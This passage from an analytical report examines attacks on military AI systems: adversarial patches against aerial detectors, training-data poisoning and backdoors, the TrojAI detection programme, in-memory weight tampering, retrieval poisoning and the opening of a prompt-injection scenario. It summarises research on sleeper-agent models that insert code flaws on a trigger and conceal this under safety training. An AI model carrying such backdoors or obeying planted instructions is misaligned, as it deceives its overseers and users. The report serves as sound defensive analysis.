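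The Dutch team also found that a patch beside the aircraft was much less effective than one on top of it, lowering average precision to 83.3%, compared with 99.0% for noise. A less colourful patch was also less effective. The team expected a printed patch to have a similar effect on a real aircraft but had not tested one.

### Two outdoor trials with opposite results

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, printed their adversarial patches. They trained a YOLOv3 car detector on overhead photographs and computed the patches using its weights and several hundred pictures of each test site. One design was a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres for a car's roof, and the other was three 3.2-metre strips for the ground around the car. The team filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and a car park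 from a drone at 60 metres.

Du and colleagues measured the objectness score, the detector's confidence that a box contains any object. This table, calculated from their results, shows how far the score fell on average. The outdoor ranges cover different cars, lighting and motion.

| Site and placement | Computed patch, digital | Random pattern, digital | Computed patch, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
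| Side street, on the roof | 71% | 29% | 66–80% |
| Side street, around the car | 81% | 22% | 25–57% |
| Car park, on the roof | 88% | 51% | 25–79% |

On the side street, the roof patches did about as well outdoors as in the edited images. The trial's weakness is that it tested no random pattern outdoors, so the last column compares patched cars with bare ones. In the car park, the scores of two of the three cars fell by 49% and 25%, no more than with a random pattern in the edited images, so the computed pattern may have contributed little to those two results. That explanation is much less plausible for the roof results on the side street, where a random pattern lowered scores by only 29% in the edited images.

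Adversarial patches failed in a trial in the Californian desert, which Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*. A drone followed a Jeep, mostly from a height of 400 feet (about 120 metres). The team, most of whom worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, fixed patches four feet square to the Jeep's roof and laid others along its route. They found no frame in 22 video sequences in which a patch worked as intended.

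The same kind of patch had worked well in digital tests. Against one of the team's four models, a computed patch cut average precision from 71% to 2%, while a random patch of the same size left it at 71%. Printed patches still caused false detections in close-up phone photographs, so printing had not made them ineffective.

Hartnett and colleagues suspect that the problem was scale. In the satellite images used to develop one of the patches, each pixel covered 30 centimetres of ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide corresponded to an object 48 metres across. The printed version was 1.2 metres across, 40 times smaller. In a digital test, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect completely.

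Differences in method may explain why the two trials reached different conclusions. Du's team computed its patches at roughly the size they would have in the scene, with random changes in scale, rotation and brightness, and then filmed from the planned height. Hartnett's team left out such variations for all but one patch, which varied only in scale and did no better than the others. It also used an attack designed to cause false detections on the patch and suppress real ones elsewhere in the picture. The team itself remarks that this is an odd choice for a patch on the roof of the vehicle to be hidden.

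So a patch can work when the attacker has the detector's weights and knows the site and the camera's height. Hartnett's conclusion that patches are not a major threat to overhead detection seems too broad for an experiment with a fortyfold mismatch in scale. But Du's attacker could photograph the target area from the enemy's viewpoint in advance, which an army hiding from a drone can rarely do.

### Where to put the patch

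Du's table also shows that the strips around the car worked better than the roof patch in digital tests but worse outdoors. Woo and Lee (2026) studied this in more detail in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*. Their detector was again YOLOv3, trained on everyday photographs and fine-tuned on more than 25,000 overhead images of cars. They assumed white-box access and compared three placements: a sheet on the roof, three strips around the car, and two strips at its sides. For each placement, they computed one patch with random changes in geometry and colour and another that added simulated weather to these changes. They used a random pattern as the control.

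Without the simulated weather, the three strips reduced the objectness score by 85.51%, the roof patch by 72.59% and the two side strips by 67.43%. The random controls reduced it by 20.65%, 29.06% and 15.66%, respectively. Outdoors, on two cars parked in the sun, the roof patch was more effective than the three strips, reducing the score by about 75% and 72%, compared with 57% and 25% for the strips.

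These outdoor figures repeat earlier results. Woo and Lee credit the table to Du and colleagues, and all eleven values and the video frame totals match the 2021 paper. There has been one outdoor trial of this design, and its results for the strips come from two cars.

Woo and Lee suggest that the strips work by disturbing the detector's view of the surroundings, and so must lie in exactly the right position relative to the car. A roof patch, by contrast, moves with the car and stays in view. Their explanation is plausible, and shifting the strips by measured amounts could test it, but the outdoor trial did not do so.

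Even the digital ranking depends on the measure. The roof patch cut average precision from 56.2% to 6.0%, slightly more than the three strips, which cut it to 7.5%. Patches trained with simulated weather were also stronger in all three placements by average precision. Woo and Lee conclude that such training doesn't help the attacker, which is true of objectness scores. Average precision seems the more relevant measure here because it depends on which cars the detector finds. The control also looks more important by this measure, because a random pattern on the roof lowered average precision to 20.0%, a drop nearly three quarters as large as the one the computed patch caused.

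### Printed decals on model vehicles

In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) accounted for the limits of printing when computing the decal. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, then restricted the software to colours the printer had produced. They also removed detail too fine for a camera to pick up from the air and kept the decal small enough to fit a flat panel on a vehicle.

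The main experiment took place in a simulated city with ten vehicles. The team computed the decals using seven of them and tested the decals on the other three, in 2,534 views from heights of 19 to 63 metres. The team had white-box access to two models: the detector RetinaNet, which draws boxes around objects, and the segmentation model SegFormer-B0, which labels every pixel. It then tested the decals on eleven models in all. The control was an ordinary cargo marking of the same size.

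The printable decal succeeded against the four detectors in 2.9% to 5.3% of cases, depending on the model, and the plain marking in 1.1% to 4.9%. On FCOS, the decal succeeded in 5.3% of cases and the marking in 4.9%, so nearly all of the decal's apparent success came from having something on the roof. Segmentation models were more vulnerable. On SegFormer-B0, the decal succeeded in 12.7% of cases and the marking in 0.1%.

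Seen from almost directly overhead, the decal defeated SegFormer-B0 in 69.1% of cases at heights below 30 metres, but in only 3.6% above 50 metres. From higher up, each pixel averages over more of the pattern.

The team also measured how much less often an attack succeeds when one printed pattern has to work in every situation. On 24 selected views, the all-purpose decal succeeded in 41.7%. When the software computed a new printable pattern for each view, the attack succeeded in all 24. The radar attack that bends images also computes a new distortion for each picture, so its 78.6% success rate is for an easier task than an army with a single printed pattern would face.

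For the physical test, Shrestha and colleagues put decals on two die-cast model vehicles. A model at a fortieth of full size, photographed from a fortieth of the distance, fills as many pixels as the real vehicle would. They took 24 pairs of photographs, each with and without the decal, and 21 of the pairs corresponded to heights within the simulated range. RetinaNet found the vehicle in every photograph from those 21 pairs. The decal worked once at closer range, but the team excluded that case because the equivalent height was below the simulated range.

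### What no successes in 21 attempts means

If a decal works with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in 21 attempts is (1 − p)²¹. The team's upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) ≈ 0.133

None of the 21 attempts succeeded, which is compatible with any true success rate from zero to 13.3% at 95% confidence. The team's simulated rate for near-overhead views, 12.1%, falls inside that range, although the paper does not specify which model this rate is for. If the true rate were 12.1%, 21 independent attempts would all fail about 7% of the time, slightly above the 5% threshold for ruling that rate out.

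The attempts were also not independent, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera poses. If all photographs from one pose succeed or fail together, the experiment amounts to seven attempts. The same formula then gives an upper bound of about 35%, and the chance of missing a true rate of 12.1% rises to about 40%.

A test is underpowered when it would often miss an effect of the size that matters, so finding no effect in such a test is only weak evidence that none exists. Shrestha and colleagues therefore report that they detected no transfer from simulation to print, but do not claim there is none. They estimate that settling the question would take around a hundred usable pairs. They also warn against applying the 13.3% bound to full-size vehicles outdoors, since they photographed toy vehicles indoors and on a driveway. They could not test segmentation, where the simulated attack was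 strongest, because the model outlined the bare toy vehicles well enough in only 5 of the 24 photographs.

The paper cites Hartnett's trial and Woo and Lee's as independent evidence of a gap between digital and physical results. This evidence is weaker than it appears because Woo and Lee's outdoor figures come from Du, and in those figures the roof patches tested on a side street lost almost none of their effectiveness outdoors.

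An attack can also fail because of a fault in the attacker's software, which can make the target model look more robust than it is. In one of the team's simulations, a white-box attack on the model UPerNet-Swin-T succeeded in 0.5% of cases, about the same as the plain marking. The team found that the optimisation had gone wrong, and after they fixed it, the success rate rose to 5.9%.

### From single frames to a passing vehicle

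All these rates are for single pictures, but a drone films video. Knowing that a patch hides a vehicle in 13.3% of frames, for example, is not enough to calculate how often it hides the vehicle in five consecutive frames.

If the frames are independent, the chance that the patch works in all five is 0.133⁵, or about one in 24,000, which is useless to the attacker. If the frames are fully correlated, so that the patch works in all five or in none, the same per-frame average gives a 13.3% chance, which could be useful.

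Consecutive frames are probably almost fully correlated, because five frames at 25 frames a second last a fifth of a second, and the light, angle and height hardly change in that time. The experiments also suggest that an attack's success depends heavily on the particular vehicle and viewpoint. In Du's car park, the blue car's score fell by 79% and the white car's by 25%. In the test with model vehicles, one of the seven poses accounted for nearly all of the small average drop in confidence. Waiting for a few more frames is therefore a poor defence, and looking again from another direction or height is better. Averages over frames do not show how often a vehicle stays hidden for a whole pass of the drone, which a commander would want to know.

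### Several sensors at once

A printed sheet that confuses a camera should have little effect on radar, because thin dry paper is nearly transparent to radar waves. Using both sensors should therefore make the attacker's job harder, but this depends on how the software combines them.

Suppose, for illustration, that a patch defeats the camera 13% of the time and jamming independently defeats the radar 41% of the time. If the system reports a vehicle when either sensor finds one, the attacker must defeat both to hide it and succeeds about 5% of the time. If the system requires both sensors to agree, defeating one is enough, and the attacker succeeds about 49% of the time. However, requiring agreement reduces false alarms. It also protects better against decoys, since a fake launcher must then fool both sensors, so no single rule is best against both hiding and decoys.

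This again assumes independence, but trees or a suitable cover may hide a vehicle from both sensors at once. None of the experiments here attacked a system that combines sensors, so these percentages are calculations rather than experimental results.

### Models the attacker does not have

In the experiments above, the attackers with the highest success rates all had the model's weights. The ship patch, computed on one version of YOLOv5, also lowered the accuracy of five other YOLO models. However, these models are closely related, and a rival army's detector might differ much more.

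Shrestha and colleagues tested a decal computed for one segmentation model on that model and on another that shares part of its design. It outperformed the plain marking by 15.2 percentage points on the first model and by 3.2 points on the second, so the attack transferred but lost about four fifths of its effect.

Hartnett's trial includes the case closest to Lantern, whose contractor fine-tuned a public model. The team ran a public detector and three fine-tuned versions of it on every desert picture that contained a patch. The patches failed even against the models the team had computed them for, so the trial could not show whether a working patch would still work after fine-tuning.

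### Defences that researchers have tested

Zhang's group tested three defences against its bending attack on one radar network. The attack succeeded 81.7% of the time without a defence and 63.0% after adversarial training. Randomised smoothing, despite its guarantee against small changes, reduced the success rate only to 79.7%, and compressing the image as a JPEG file first reduced it to 78.6%.

The JPEG result shows how much the choice of attack matters when testing a defence. Compression cut the success of PGD, a standard attack that changes individual pixel values, from 79.1% to 46.2%. But bending moves whole regions of the picture, and compression leaves those shifts mostly intact. A defender who tested only PGD would therefore overestimate how well compression works.

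Another approach is to look for the patch instead of the vehicle. In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) trained a detector to find ten existing patches, including some from the Dutch study. The detector had an F1 score of 0.999, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. He then computed 24 new patches for cars, vans, lorries and buses, many of them partly transparent to make them less obvious.

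The new patches lowered the vehicle detector's average score from 0.55 to 0.38. But a patch detector trained on ten of them averaged 0.68 on the full set, so the patches were on average 24% more detectable than the bare vehicles. Using a patch may therefore reveal a vehicle's position. Larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles better from the vehicle detector but were also easier for the patch detector to find.

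Two black-and-white patches were exceptions. The patch detector scored only 0.13 and 0.12 on them, while they cut the vehicle score to 0.25 and 0.38. Van Etten thinks they went undetected because they looked so unlike the ten training examples. An attacker who suspects that the enemy has a patch detector can therefore try a new kind of patch, and the defender has to keep adding examples. Van Etten's tests were entirely digital, so they do not show how well a patch detector works when patches are muddy, shadowed or creased. The attacker could also set off the detector by scattering cheap printed sheets over empty fields, and an analyst would have to check each one.

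## Experiments on poisoned training data and hidden backdoors

An attacker who can alter a detector's training data can teach the detector to react to a simple marking of their choice, such as a white stripe across a roof. They don't have to compute an adversarial patch that may not work from 120 metres up.

### How a model learns a backdoor

Suppose the enemy wants Lantern to report launchers as lorries whenever they carry the stripe. It slips pictures of striped launchers, labelled "lorry", into the training set. A linear model shows what happens next. Let t be 1 if a picture contains the stripe and 0 if it does not, and let v be the weight the model gives to the stripe. The score for "lorry" is

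s = w·x + v·t

Training changes v in proportion to the slope of the loss with respect to v, which equals the slope with respect to s multiplied by t. Since t is 0 for a clean picture, only the poisoned pictures change v, and they all change it in the same direction. If each one raises v by about 0.1, and the stripe has to add 5 to the score to outweigh a launcher's ordinary features, then about 50 poisoned pictures are enough, whether the set also holds five thousand clean pictures or five million.

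For an unmarked vehicle, v·t is 0, so accuracy tests miss the backdoor. The poisoned pictures push w slightly the wrong way, since they suggest that launchers look like lorries, but the many clean pictures of launchers correct this. A deep network has no separate weight for the stripe, so clean training can disturb the backdoor, but it does little to counteract a rare trigger.

Early experiments on real networks are consistent with this. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, trace the idea to BadNets, a traffic-sign classifier that did well on test data but misread a stop sign with a simple visual mark on it. The BadNets experiments also showed that a backdoor can survive when someone retrains the model for another task, as Lantern's contractor did with its public model. Later attackers removed the most obvious clue, the wrong label. In a 2018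 method called Poison Frogs, no training picture looks suspicious by itself.

### The 250-document study

Earlier experiments on poisoning language models assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Because these models learn from so much text, poisoning them seemed to require a great deal of material. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough, regardless of the size of the training set. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

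The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. At each size, it trained a version on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The two smaller sizes also had versions trained on half and double that amount of text. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and trained every combination three times, which made 72 models.

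A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of genuine text, followed by a fixed trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the lesson would write normally until it met the trigger and then produce gibberish. To measure this, the team used perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ )

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th of n tokens. A perplexity of 50 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. The team had the model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger. It counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably damaged.

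The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. By the end of training with 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The attack worked even on the largest models, which were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000. The smallest standard model read 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion:

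420,000 / 12,000,000,000 = 0.0035%

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 = 0.00016%

An attacker who needed 0.1% of the data would have to place about 7,000 poisoned documents in the smaller set and 155,000 in the larger one. One person could write 250 web pages, but writing 155,000 and getting them all collected would take an organisation.

Souly and colleagues also tested behaviours other than gibberish, in experiments that needed less compute. They took a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. The share of poisoned data ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model did not switch languages when given a similar phrase, so a tester who guessed the trigger almost correctly would have missed the backdoor. In a third set of experiments, they fine-tuned a finished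 chatbot, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The fine-tuning result is probably the most relevant to armed forces, which rarely train a language model from scratch. It also shows that they have an advantage, because poisoned records are easier to find in a small dataset. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to give chosen phrases a negative meaning for a language model. In a military fine-tuning set of 5,000 records, 100 would be 2%. An inspector who read 100 records at random would have a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, chance of reading at least one poisoned record. In the 260-billion-token set, assuming 1,000 tokens per document, the same inspector would have about a 0.01% chance of reading one of the 250 poisoned documents.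 Finding a poisoned record helps only if the inspector recognises it, which methods like Poison Frogs are designed to prevent.

### Whether the backdoor lasts

The 250-document result applies only to backdoors that make a model produce gibberish. An officer whose assistant starts producing random characters will stop using it, so the attack makes the assistant unavailable but hardly deceives the officer. A backdoor that left one brigade out of every summary would be far more useful to an enemy, but it is not known whether 250 documents could plant it. Souly and colleagues ask whether more complex behaviour needs more data.

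The study did not test whether the backdoor remains after the further training that companies do before release to make their models helpful and safe. When the team continued training the German-switching model on clean text, the attack success rate slowly fell, and how quickly it fell depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in.

In other experiments, however, planted behaviours survived safety training. Reese and colleagues summarise one from 2024, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, in which three out of four did so after the researchers poisoned 0.1% of the original training data. One behaviour, producing gibberish, survived at 0.001%, which in a set of 260 billion tokens would mean roughly 1,500 documents of the length Souly's team used. In *Sleeper Agents*, also from 2024, researchers trained models to insert weaknesses into computer code when the prompt gave the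 year as 2024 but not when it gave 2023. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and training the models against hostile prompts sometimes taught them to recognise their trigger more exactly, which hid the behaviour better. But *Sleeper Agents* did not plant the behaviour in the original training data, and the first experiment did not scale the amount of training text to the size of the models. Neither experiment settles what would happen to Souly's backdoor in a commercial model.

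### TrojAI

A buyer who cannot inspect the training data can still examine the finished model. Although some backdoors provably escape every efficient test, detectors may still work against the kinds people normally build, and the TrojAI programme measured how well they do. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, ran the programme from 2020, and Reese and colleagues published its final report in January 2026.

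For each round, a team at NIST trained models, some clean and some with backdoors, and divided them into three sets. It published one set so that research groups could develop detectors. It kept the other two secret, one for regular testing and one for checking whether the groups had tuned their detectors too closely to the regular test set. The groups submitted finished programs, which NIST ran on isolated machines with no internet connection, so nobody outside the test team could study a test model by hand. Each program received a model and had to return the probability that the model contained a backdoor.

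Most of the detectors worked in one of two ways. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, usually with a second model trained on examples of clean and backdoored models. It is fast, but it worked best on small models. Trigger inversion searches for a small pattern that forces the model to produce one particular output whatever the rest of the input contains. Such a pattern may be a deliberately planted trigger. Trigger inversion takes much more computing than weight analysis and assumes that the trigger is small and consistent.

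The table gives the best results for trigger inversion. The score is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Models tested | Date of round | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Image classifiers | February 2021 | 0.93 |
| Classifiers of sentiment in text | March 2021 | 0.95 |
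| Object detectors | August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Image classifiers | September 2022 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors | February 2023 | 0.93 |
| Monitors of hostile network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Language models | April 2024 | 1.00 |

The perfect score for language models is surprising because the same report calls these models a "security crisis" and describes traditional detection methods as obsolete for them. One of the winning methods, BAIT, partly explains the contradiction. A backdoored model in this round had learned to produce a fixed sentence after its trigger, and BAIT searches for that sentence rather than the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the first word of an answer and checks whether the model then continues with unusual certainty to the same text, whatever the prompt. BAIT would presumably have much more trouble detecting backdoors that produce random gibberish,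 like those Souly's team planted, or that make a model leave out information, because neither kind has a fixed continuation.

The backdoors in that round were also strong. NIST admitted a model only if each trigger worked more than 95% of the time. When the testers ran the four perfect detectors on 12 language models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round on question-answering models most detectors lost less than 0.05 on weak backdoors. A weak backdoor may still be enough for an attacker who needs it to work only once, for example to get a flaw into a program. A trigger that works 30% of the time has a 97% chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts. It would not be reliable enough to hide a launcher in every frame of a video.

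Detectors also did badly on models unlike those their makers had practised on. The testers took detectors from three successive rounds, all on image classifiers, and ran them on models from the other rounds. One group's detector did well on the third of these rounds and poorly on the first two. Another group's detectors held up better with each round, so experience helped. Moving from images to text required substantial new work every time. According to Reese and colleagues, many detectors coped with new network designs and new source data but were extremely sensitive to the kind of trigger and to training settings such as the learning rate. A buyer usually knows a model's design but seldom knows the training settings or the trigger.

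Two further findings are relevant to Lantern. Backdoors were easier to hide in a large network with a simple task, because it has spare capacity. A big public model that only has to tell launchers from lorries is such a network. Backdoors were much easier to detect when the test team had fine-tuned its models from a single known original, because a program could subtract the original's weights and study the difference. The brigade could do this with its contractor's detector, as long as the public original was itself clean.

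A high score is also less useful when backdoors are rare. If one public model in a thousand has a backdoor, a detector that catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones will flag about 100 clean models for every backdoored one. Some of those alarms may have a real cause, because clean models learn shortcuts on their own, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these "natural trojans" much like planted ones.

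Removing a backdoor proved harder than finding one. TrojAI scored attempts by how much they reduced the attack success rate (ASR) and how much of the model's ability they preserved:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × ability after / ability before

A score of 1 means the backdoor was completely removed without harming the model's normal performance. The best entry on the language-model leaderboard that Reese and colleagues reproduce scored 0.52, and the triggers still worked in about 66% of cases. Even that score overstates the entry's success, because the formula treats a clean model as fully repaired. The leaderboard's averages imply that about 43% of the models were clean, so a program that changed nothing would have scored around 0.43.

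TrojAI did not cover language models with more than seven billion weights or models that act as agents. Its results may therefore not apply to the much larger commercial models that armed forces now use.

### Changing the weights directly

Someone who can write to a model's weights can plant a backdoor without poisoning its training data. Reese and colleagues describe BadEdit, a method that does this by calculating a small change to one part of a language model. It used only 15 ordinary examples and the same 15 with a trigger added. On models with 1.5 and 6 billion weights, the attack's success rate was often nearly 100%, with a negligible loss of normal performance.

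BadEdit changes the stored model, so an owner who kept a fingerprint of the original file could notice the change. According to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, the security company Eclypsium demonstrated an attack in October 2026 on the copy in a computer's memory. Eclypsium's researchers altered weights on an Nvidia platform, which greatly increased the probability that a model gave to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, the altered system told a user with chest pain to stay at home. The change took less than a minute, and the user had no sign of it.

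To carry out the attack, an intruder must already be on a network that reaches either a data processing unit (a chip that helps to run a data centre) or a baseboard management controller (a small computer that lets staff manage a server remotely). The owner must also have left certain security settings off. The intruder can then read and rewrite the machine's memory. Nvidia replied that it had reviewed "hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing new to the industry, and that strong memory protection can block the attack. Eclypsium agreed that protections exist but said they depend on how people configure them.

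Joe FitzPatrick, one of two outside specialists CNN consulted, saw no reason to doubt the results and called the attack fundamentally the same as others that exploit direct access to memory. The target is new, however, because earlier attacks rewrote memory to steal a password or crash a server, and this one changed a forecast of war. Checking the stored model file would reveal nothing wrong, because the attack leaves it intact. A TrojAI detector run before deployment would also have missed the attack, because the model was still clean. Reloading the weights from the file should undo the damage unless the intruder returns, but it would not remove a backdoor learned in training.

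### Poisoning retrieved documents

The documents a system looks up may be the easiest target. Retrieval software typically turns the question and the stored passages into lists of numbers, then compares these to rank the passages. An attacker needs one false passage that ranks among, say, the top five for a particular question. That passage competes only with honest passages about the same subject, so a million documents on other subjects offer no protection. For a question about the state of one bridge near the border, there may be only two honest passages.

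Planting a false passage differs from prompt injection because the passage contains false facts and no instructions. It also differs from poisoning the training data because the passage takes effect as soon as the system has indexed it and stops having an effect when somebody deletes it, and a log can record which answers used it.

Most of the public evidence concerns the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, counted about 150 of these sites. The Decoder reported that one of them gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit group, concluded that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers. Its researchers called this "LLM grooming", but they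 wrote only of a "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. Its researchers then wrote that 3.6 million articles from 2024 "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems", as quoted in Nukta's *Russian disinformation infects AI*. Testing 15 stories can show that chatbots repeat some of them, but it cannot show what happened to 3.6 million articles.

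It also doesn't show that the articles changed any model's weights. The headline of Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) refers to training data, but the NewsGuard passage that Meduza quotes refers to "retrieved data". A chatbot that links to a Pravda page has usually just fetched it. To find out whether the model learned the story in training, a tester would have to turn off web search and ask again.

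*LLMs grooming or data voids* (2025), a small peer-reviewed study in a Harvard journal, found little evidence of grooming. It explains the references to Kremlin-linked sites as a result of "data voids", subjects on which credible sources have published almost nothing. An investigation by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a disinformation research group, supports this explanation. Riddle reports that questions about NATO or peace talks drew links to pro-Kremlin sources far more often than questions about Ukrainian refugees, while the language of the question hardly mattered.

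But an adversary can fill a data void on purpose, so finding one does not rule out manipulation. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), the institute's account of its investigation, cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may do this. The evidence supports a modest version of the claim, that the network's pages reach some chatbots through search, mostly where little else is available. This should still worry a brigade, since many of its questions concern obscure places that no reliable newspaper covers.

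The 250-document study is not evidence for the stronger claim. Its trigger was a phrase that occurred nowhere in the clean text, so nothing in that text contradicted what the model learned from the poisoned documents. A false story about the war in Ukraine would have to compete with a vast amount of honest writing on the same events. Souly's team did not measure how many false articles it would take to outweigh that writing.

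### Is poisoning already a practical threat?

Hershkovitz (2026) writes in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), that poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" but a practical method. He supports this with four cases he labels real-world incidents.

The first is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted. Tay learned from strangers on Twitter as it talked to them, but few military systems would learn this way.

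The second is a research demonstration from 2023. Researchers showed that an attacker could edit Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot, so that the false text would stay in the training copy even after volunteers corrected the live page. They estimated that this could affect at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia documents. They also showed that buying expired web domains for about $60 would give an attacker control of 0.01% of a large set of training images. That is about 60 times the share that sufficed against Souly's largest model. Images and text are not directly comparable, but the difference suggests that getting material into public data is the easy part of an attack. Nobody has shown that an adversary has used either method.

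The third case is also a laboratory study. Researchers poisoned a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, changing the predicted dose for three quarters of patients by an average of 93%. Hershkovitz makes clear in his description that this was research, but in his executive summary he lists it beside Tay without noting that it was an experiment.

On the Pravda network, he adds that investigators found more than 1,900 links to its sites in 44 language editions of Wikipedia, including 922 in Russian and 580 in Ukrainian. Many developers train on Wikipedia, so this is a plausible route into a model's weights. He concludes that the operation "successfully poisons AI training data", but the links show only that the material could have been collected, and he gives no measurements of a model before and after training on it.

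His chapter on military systems describes what poisoning could do to target recognition, satellite surveillance and logistics, but names no case where poisoning has affected them. Its best-known example, stickers that made a classifier misread a stop sign, comes from a study of evasion attacks on unpoisoned models.

Hershkovitz argues that an absence of known cases is weak evidence of safety, because a backdoor can lie dormant until a war supplies its trigger. Employers have also accused insiders of tampering with training. Reese and colleagues mention a report that an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, sabotaged the company's models by altering code. The evidence suggests that poisoning is feasible and cheap enough for a state to attempt, which justifies spending money on checking where data and models come from. However, the primer's evidence does not justify telling a commander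 that enemies are already poisoning military systems.

### Poisoning as a weapon

Major Aaron Conti, an army lawyer, argues in *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Lieber Institute, US Military Academy at West Point, 2025) that the United States should secretly poison the training data of Chinese and Russian military systems. An enemy drone might then fail to recognise American vehicles.

His main argument is that corrupting data takes far fewer resources than finding the corruption. An enemy that merely suspects tampering may stop trusting its software and go back to slower human judgement. He proposes to work under Title 50, the part of American law that governs covert action, which requires a presidential finding and notice to Congress. He thinks recruiting an engineer inside the enemy's programme would be the surest way in, but also the riskiest.

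Conti wants planners to follow the principles of the law of armed conflict even in peacetime, when they are not strictly binding. He says planners should choose systems that identify military vehicles, avoid those that serve civilians, and design triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. He also withdraws the claim that poisoning will "ensure misidentification" and says instead that it may make misidentification statistically more likely.

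The main objection to poisoning data is that the corrupted data spreads. Armies build on the same public datasets and models as hospitals, power companies and car makers. Hershkovitz calls this a one-to-many risk, because a single poisoned resource reaches thousands of systems. An attacker who poisons a public set of vehicle pictures to blind a Chinese drone may also affect a delivery van's camera in Brazil or an American detector. Conti himself notes how much the United States relies on open and commercial data. Recruiting an engineer to poison a closed military dataset would avoid most of this spread, but the operation would no longer be cheap.

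Civilians are at risk even if the poisoned data never leaves the enemy's army. A detector trained to classify an American armoured vehicle as a lorry will also be less accurate on real lorries, unless the backdoor is very precise, and the enemy may keep firing with it. Conti expects some adversaries to keep using degraded systems if they "still yield destructive results", and he counts the systems' worse performance as a benefit. A missile is most likely to hit the wrong vehicle in these cases. He recognises that the enemy could then blame the United States, and recommends careful targeting and preparing public messages in advance. The messages might limit the damage to America's reputation, but they would not protect civilians.

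His two aims also conflict. Poisoning that stays secret can cause errors at a chosen moment but cannot make the enemy lose confidence beforehand. Once the enemy suspects poisoning, it may lose confidence, but its engineers will look for the backdoor, retrain on older data, or compare the model's weights with a clean copy. The TrojAI results suggest that comparing the weights would often find the backdoor.

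## Experiments on hidden instructions in documents

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker writes instructions into an email, web page or report that a language model later reads while working for somebody else. The attack does not change the model's weights, so comparing them with a clean copy cannot reveal it.

### Why models confuse data with instructions

A language model calculates the probability of each possible next token from everything that comes before it:

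P(next token | developer's rules, user's question, retrieved documents)

The three items after the bar reach the model as a single sequence. Developers put markers between them and train the model to give the rules the most weight and the documents the least. This makes the model less likely to follow a command in a document, but every token in the document still affects the result.

The NIST taxonomy likens the flaw to SQL injection. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls that comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), because SQL injection can be fully prevented. In a parameterised query, the programmer fixes the command first, and the database then treats whatever the user types as a value, even if it looks like a command. Language models have no such mechanism, and David C thinks they may never have one. He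 describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that an outsider can trick into using its privileges.

Military documents make the problem harder. An operations order consists largely of instructions, and an officer may want an assistant to act on them. The model therefore can't ignore every command in a document, and has to work out from the text whose commands to follow.

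### From a planted document to a leak

Suppose Lantern's language model also works as a staff officer's assistant that can search the officer's files, read public web pages and send messages. The officer asks for a summary of overnight activity on the border road. The search returns several passages, including one from a web page that the enemy controls. That passage contains hidden text addressed to the assistant.

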